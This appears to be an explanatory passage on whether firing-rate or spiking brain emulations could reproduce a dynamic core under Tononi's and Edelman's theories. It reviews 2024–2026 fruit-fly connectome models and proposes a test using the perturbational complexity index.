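But the theory requires the grain at which the computer's own parts have the greatest integrated information, so we can't choose a grain because it gives the answer we want. The condition from *Intrinsic Units* is a further obstacle, because the bits of a stored number mostly don't affect one another and so would not form a single unit. The verdict on computers therefore depends partly on a rule about units that someone could reject while still accepting that consciousness requires causal power.

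Simulating every spike would not help, because the program would still run on the same kind of processor. On Tononi's theory, the choice between rates and spikes affects how accurately a program predicts the brain, but makes little difference to whether the computer running it is conscious.

The choice of hardware could make a large difference. An engineer could build a chip with a separate circuit for each neuronal group and direct physical connections between the circuits. Each circuit might represent its group's firing rate as a voltage that continuously affected the others, without spikes. Such a chip could in principle have high integrated information at whatever grain its circuits had the most causal power, even if that grain differed from the brain's.

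Edelman's test for consciousness couldn't distinguish this chip from a conventional computer running the same model, because both would give the same reports. Tononi's theory, however, could count the chip as conscious and the computer as having almost no experience.

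## Testing a firing-rate emulation for the core

Tononi's and Edelman's verdicts on computers do not settle whether a firing-rate model can reproduce the interactions among neuronal groups that would make up a core. Researchers could test this for a particular network by simulating it once with spikes and once with only firing rates, then comparing the results. But brain emulation projects usually choose one kind of unit at the outset and check the finished model against average firing rates or behaviour.

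### Rates and spikes in current emulations

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report sets consciousness aside, but its scales for rating models are useful here. On the scale for neurons, units with only a firing rate rank below point neurons, which fire spikes but have no shape, and point neurons rank below neurons divided into compartments. A separate scale for timing ranks steps of hundreds of milliseconds below steps short enough to follow spikes. A model that tracked each group's population rate every millisecond would therefore score low for its neurons and fairly high for its timing.

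The examples that Zanichelli and colleagues review differ from animal to animal:

- In the worm *C. elegans*, researchers think that only a few of the 300 neurons spike. A 2024 model, BAAIWorm, simulates detailed voltages in 136 of them.
- For larval zebrafish, a model called simZFish uses firing rates, with one unit for each population of similar neurons. It can hold its position in moving water by sight, both in simulation and as a robot.
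- For the mouse, the Allen Institute's 2020 model of visual cortex surrounds about 52,000 detailed spiking neurons with 179,000 point neurons.
- For humans, the Digital Twin Brain has 86 billion spiking point neurons. It needs 14,012 graphics processors and runs at least 65 times slower than a real brain.

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues that spiking models of this size can't replace mean-field models, which describe whole populations by their average activity. A spiking model that large has so many variables that it is hard to explore its settings, fit it to one person or work out why it behaves as it does.

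A model can also simulate spikes without anyone having checked their timing. The Digital Twin Brain was fitted to functional MRI, which is far too slow to show individual spikes. Nobody can currently check a whole-brain model spike by spike because, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

### Two fly models from 2024

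Whole-brain simulation has gone furthest in the fruit fly. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) and *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) were published within a month of each other. Both models started from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, but they took very different approaches.

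| | Lappalainen and colleagues | Shiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Motion pathways for one eye | Whole brain |
| Neurons | 45,669 | 127,400 |
| Activity | Continuous voltages | Spikes |
| Free parameters | 734 | 1 |
| Fitted to | Detecting motion in film clips | One motor neuron's response to sugar |
| Checked against | 26 earlier studies | 164 testable predictions |

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their network to estimate motion, without fitting it to any recordings of neural activity. They then examined how the individual neurons in the network behaved. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether a cell type prefers light or dark for all 32 types whose preference was known from experiments. They also identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, that detect the direction of motion.

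Many neurons in the fly's early visual system don't spike. The units in this network represent voltages, and the nonlinear step in the equations represents the release of neurotransmitter. The model's success shows how much we can learn about neurons from their wiring and a task. Although modellers often use the same kind of equation to approximate firing rates, this success is weak evidence about whether rates can replace spikes in a brain that uses spikes.

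Shiu and colleagues used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose charge, and fire when their voltage reaches a threshold. The one free parameter was the strength of a single synapse. Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% excluding a screen in which most cell types had no effect. The wiring mattered. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, but after the modellers shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only one of 100 simulations.

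Most of these predictions were about whether a neuron responds or is needed for a response, not exactly when it fires. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and that its precise dynamics may be inaccurate too. A rate model with the same wiring might have passed many of the same tests.

The equations also make a neuron in this model rather insensitive to millisecond timing. It fires when its voltage has risen by 7 millivolts (mV). Each input acts through a synapse that decays over 5 ms, and the membrane then smooths the effect over 20 ms. Spikes arriving through 170 synapses at once would raise a resting neuron's voltage by about 7.4 mV if it had no threshold, so the neuron fires. If the spikes arrive evenly over 10 ms, the rise is still 7.1 mV. They have to be spread over about 20 ms, which gives 6.4 mV, before the neuron fails to fire.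 Timing could matter more when excitation and inhibition compete, but a model that uses spikes doesn't necessarily depend on their exact timing.

Researchers have since widely reused Shiu's equations. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) ran them, without retuning, on a wiring map that includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) moved the model to a chip designed for spiking networks and compared the neurons' average spike rates with those in the original simulation. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) also simulated spikes across the whole brain, then measured each neuron's preferred orientation by its firing rate.

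Some modellers still prefer firing rates for particular circuits. *A dynamical system approach to modeling neural network activity in Drosophila orientation* (2026) uses them for the circuit that tracks a fly's heading, and describes its model as a coarse-grained version of integrate-and-fire dynamics. *The cyborg fly* (2026) uses spiking neurons for the brain and a separate rate model for the rhythm of the legs.

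In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that Shiu had joined, publicly showed a simulated fly walking and grooming, controlled by 139,255 spiking neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) says the fly's behaviour is 91% accurate, but that figure probably comes from the 2024 predictions about neurons. The simulated fly can't form memories because its synapses don't change.

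*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Virtual flies were soon playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that most of these demonstrations with available source code don't run a complete loop from the senses to movement. One virtual fly had learned a single track of its game and made little use of what it saw. Mineault adds that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains aren't conscious.

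None of this work tested for a dynamic core. In Shiu's model, every neuron is silent without stimulation, so the resting model has none of the variation in activity that measures of the core require.

### Four designs for an emulation

Someone who wanted an emulation to reproduce a core could choose among four designs. The table compares them for a group of 1,000 neurons that each fire 20 times per second.

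| Design | Values per second | Dependences it can hold | Dependences it must lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed rates, 100 ms | 10 | Changes in rate that groups share for longer than a window | Order and delay within a window |
| Instantaneous population rates, 1 ms | 1,000 | Volleys, fast rhythms and delays between groups | Which neurons in a group fire together |
| Rates with phase, 100 ms | 20 | Which groups are active at the same point in a cycle | Irregular timing within a cycle |
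| Individual spikes | About 20,000 | All of the above, and patterns among particular neurons | Whatever happens below the level of a spike |

Windowed rates can recover the size of a fast dependence but not its cause. A modeller can get the right correlation by feeding two groups the same noise, but cutting the connections between the groups would then leave the correlation intact.

Instantaneous population rates can keep such effects tied to the connections that produce them, but they still need some noise to match each group's random fluctuations.

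Rates with phase take far less computation, but a phase marks only one moment in each cycle, so it can't describe a group that fires two volleys per cycle or fires at irregular intervals. The modeller would need a second phase for a fast rhythm nested in a slow one.

A spiking model can have every dependence in the table, but they will be the right ones only if its neurons and connections are right. It can also lose some timing detail. *The cyborg fly* updates its neurons every 0.1 ms, while one version of the Loihi 2 model used steps of 1 ms. The connectome records only chemical synapses, so *The cyborg fly* had to add some fast electrical connections by hand.

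*Macroscopic Description for Networks of Spiking Neurons* (Ernest Montbrió, Diego Pazó and Alex Roxin, 2015) derives a model with two variables per population that, in one special case, gives both the rate and the synchrony of a spiking network exactly. In simplified units, the firing rate *r* and mean voltage *v* follow d*r*/d*t* = Δ/π + 2*rv* and d*v*/d*t* = *v*² + η + *Jr* + *I* − π²*r*², where η is the typical constant input to a neuron, Δ is how much that input varies between neurons, *J* is the strength of the connections and *I* is any further input. A standard measure of synchrony, which runs from 0 to 1, can be calculated from *r* and *v*. The rate alone isn't enough to determine it, because when π*r* = 1, synchrony is 0 if *v* = 0 but 0.45 if *v* = 1. The equations are exact only for infinitely many "quadratic" integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage accelerates towards infinity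 at each spike and restarts from minus infinity. Every neuron must also connect equally to every other, and their constant inputs must follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Real neuronal groups meet none of these conditions exactly, but the result proves that a model can represent synchrony without representing individual spikes.

### Comparing a network with its rate model

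Because nobody can record every spike in a brain, the best reference for a test is a simulated network, in which the experimenter knows every spike and connection. The test could go like this:

1. Simulate a spiking network of 20 groups, each with 1,000 neurons, for 20 minutes. It should stay active without a stimulus.
2. Fit a rate model to part of that activity. Keep the map of connections between groups, and adjust the gains, delays and noise.
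3. Convert the rate model's output into spike counts. Compare the two models' covariances, cluster boundaries and neural complexity in windows of 5, 20, 100 and 500 ms.
4. Disturb both models in ways that played no part in the fitting, and compare what changes.
5. As a control, jitter the spikes in the spiking network and measure it again.

The emulation's wiring should resemble that of the thalamocortical system, where the theory expects a core. A fly's brain might be a poor substitute. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* found that small, independent circuits best describe the fly brain's likely dynamics, even though short paths between almost any two neurons could let signals spread widely. Stimulating one of these circuits had little effect on neurons outside it. The analysis relied on a model, and according to the paper, experiments must still establish how far signals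 spread in a real fly brain.

Twenty groups have only about a million subsets, so a computer can calculate the cluster index of every one. The experimenter should compare the models at the same window length and over runs of equal duration. A 20-minute run contains 240,000 windows of 5 ms but only 2,400 of 500 ms. With so few long windows, chance correlations alone would give 20 independent groups an apparent integration of about 0.04 nats, roughly 100 times as much as in the short windows.

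The rate model will never match the spiking network exactly, and even two runs of the spiking network will differ. Repeating the spiking simulation with different noise would show how much its measures vary by chance. A rate model whose results fall within that range is as close a match as one could reasonably expect.

The disturbances are essential because a model can match every covariance and still have the wrong causal connections. Suppose groups A and B have a correlation of 0.5. In the spiking network, A drives B, but in the fitted rate model the correlation comes from noise that reaches both groups. If B responds linearly, silencing A removes a quarter of B's variance in the spiking network but has no effect on B in the rate model. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly argue that tests of emulation in general should include controlled disturbances as well as predictions of activity.

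Useful disturbances include silencing a group, weakening the long-range connections by 20%, slowing conduction, and briefly stimulating a group that received no stimulus during fitting. The experimenter should choose them in advance to avoid the temptation to keep adjusting the rate model until it passes.

The jittered network should be compared with a version in which every spike arrives exactly 4 ms late. Jitter can only delay spikes, because a simulated spike can't arrive before its neuron fires. Adding a random delay of 0–8 ms to every spike therefore also slows signals by 4 ms on average, and this slowing alone could break up a cluster.

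Fitting a second spiking network with the same data and method as the rate model would also help. If the rate model fails and the second spiking network succeeds, the lack of spikes is a plausible reason. If both fail, the cause may be the data or the fitting method.

### The perturbational complexity index

Researchers already use a single number to summarize how a brain responds to a disturbance. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues, including Tononi, introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). They calculated it as follows:

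1. They stimulated a patch of cortex repeatedly with magnetic pulses, recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and averaged the responses.
2. They estimated where in the cortex the activity came from. For each place and moment, they entered a 1 in a table if the response was significantly larger than the activity before the pulse, and a 0 if it wasn't.
3. They ran a compression algorithm, Lempel–Ziv, that counts the distinct patterns in the table.
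4. They normalized the count, so that a response wouldn't score highly just because it was large.

The formula is:

PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* *H*)

Here *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *H* is the entropy of an entry, given the proportion of 1s. If a table has 30,000 entries and a tenth of them are 1s, *H* is 0.47 bits. The PCI is then 0.53 with 500 distinct patterns and 0.26 with 250.

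Casali and colleagues found values of 0.44–0.67 in healthy, awake people and 0.12–0.31 in people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. A response that stays near the stimulated patch scores low because most of the table is empty. A response that spreads everywhere in the same form also scores low because it compresses well. The index is therefore highest when a response combines integration and differentiation, broadly in line with the dynamic core hypothesis.

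An experimenter could stimulate the same group in the spiking network and the rate model, then compute a PCI for each from the activity of all 20 groups. In a rate model without noise, activity can be perfectly steady before the pulse, so even a minuscule response would pass the significance test. The table could then fill with 1s for reasons unrelated to the interactions. Giving both models the same level of background fluctuation would avoid this.

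Equal scores wouldn't prove that the models had the same core. The PCI depends on how many different patterns the response contains, not on which groups produce them. If two groups exchanged their responses, the score would hardly change, even though one group might belong to the main cluster and the other might not. Reversing the response in time would also give a similar score. A one-way chain of groups with varied delays could produce a complicated response without any reentry.

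Averaging also hides differences. If a group responds strongly after every pulse but at an unpredictable time, its average response may look weak. For these reasons, the experimenter should compare the tables entry by entry, along with the cluster boundaries. Unequal scores would be more informative than equal ones, because two models with very different PCIs can't be responding to the pulse in the same way.

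### Results that would count for and against rates

The jitter control determines how much the rest of the test can show. If jitter changes neither the clusters nor the responses to disturbances, the network doesn't depend on fine timing. A rate model's success would then support using rates to emulate that network, but it wouldn't show whether they can emulate one in which timing matters.

The best result for firing rates would be a population-rate model that reproduces the original spiking network, including its responses to every new disturbance, even though jitter clearly changes that network's clusters. That would mean the model had captured the effects of timing without simulating individual spikes. If windowed rates failed the same test, it would be sensible to conclude that an emulation needs short time steps. If rates with phase succeeded where windowed rates failed, the emulation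 would need to represent when groups are active relative to one another, but perhaps not every millisecond of their activity.

The strongest evidence against a rate emulation would be if swapping spikes between neurons in the same group moved the cluster boundaries, because no model with one rate per group could reproduce that. Smaller groups could help, but they might have to be so small that simulating their spikes would be simpler. It would also count against rates if a rate model matched the undisturbed network but failed after new disturbances, provided that the second spiking network passed.

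The experimenter should repeat the test with strong and weak background input. Timing matters less when neurons are already close to firing, so a rate model could pass in one state and fail in the other. For an emulation of a waking brain, a clear failure in the more realistic state should count for more than a pass in the easier one.
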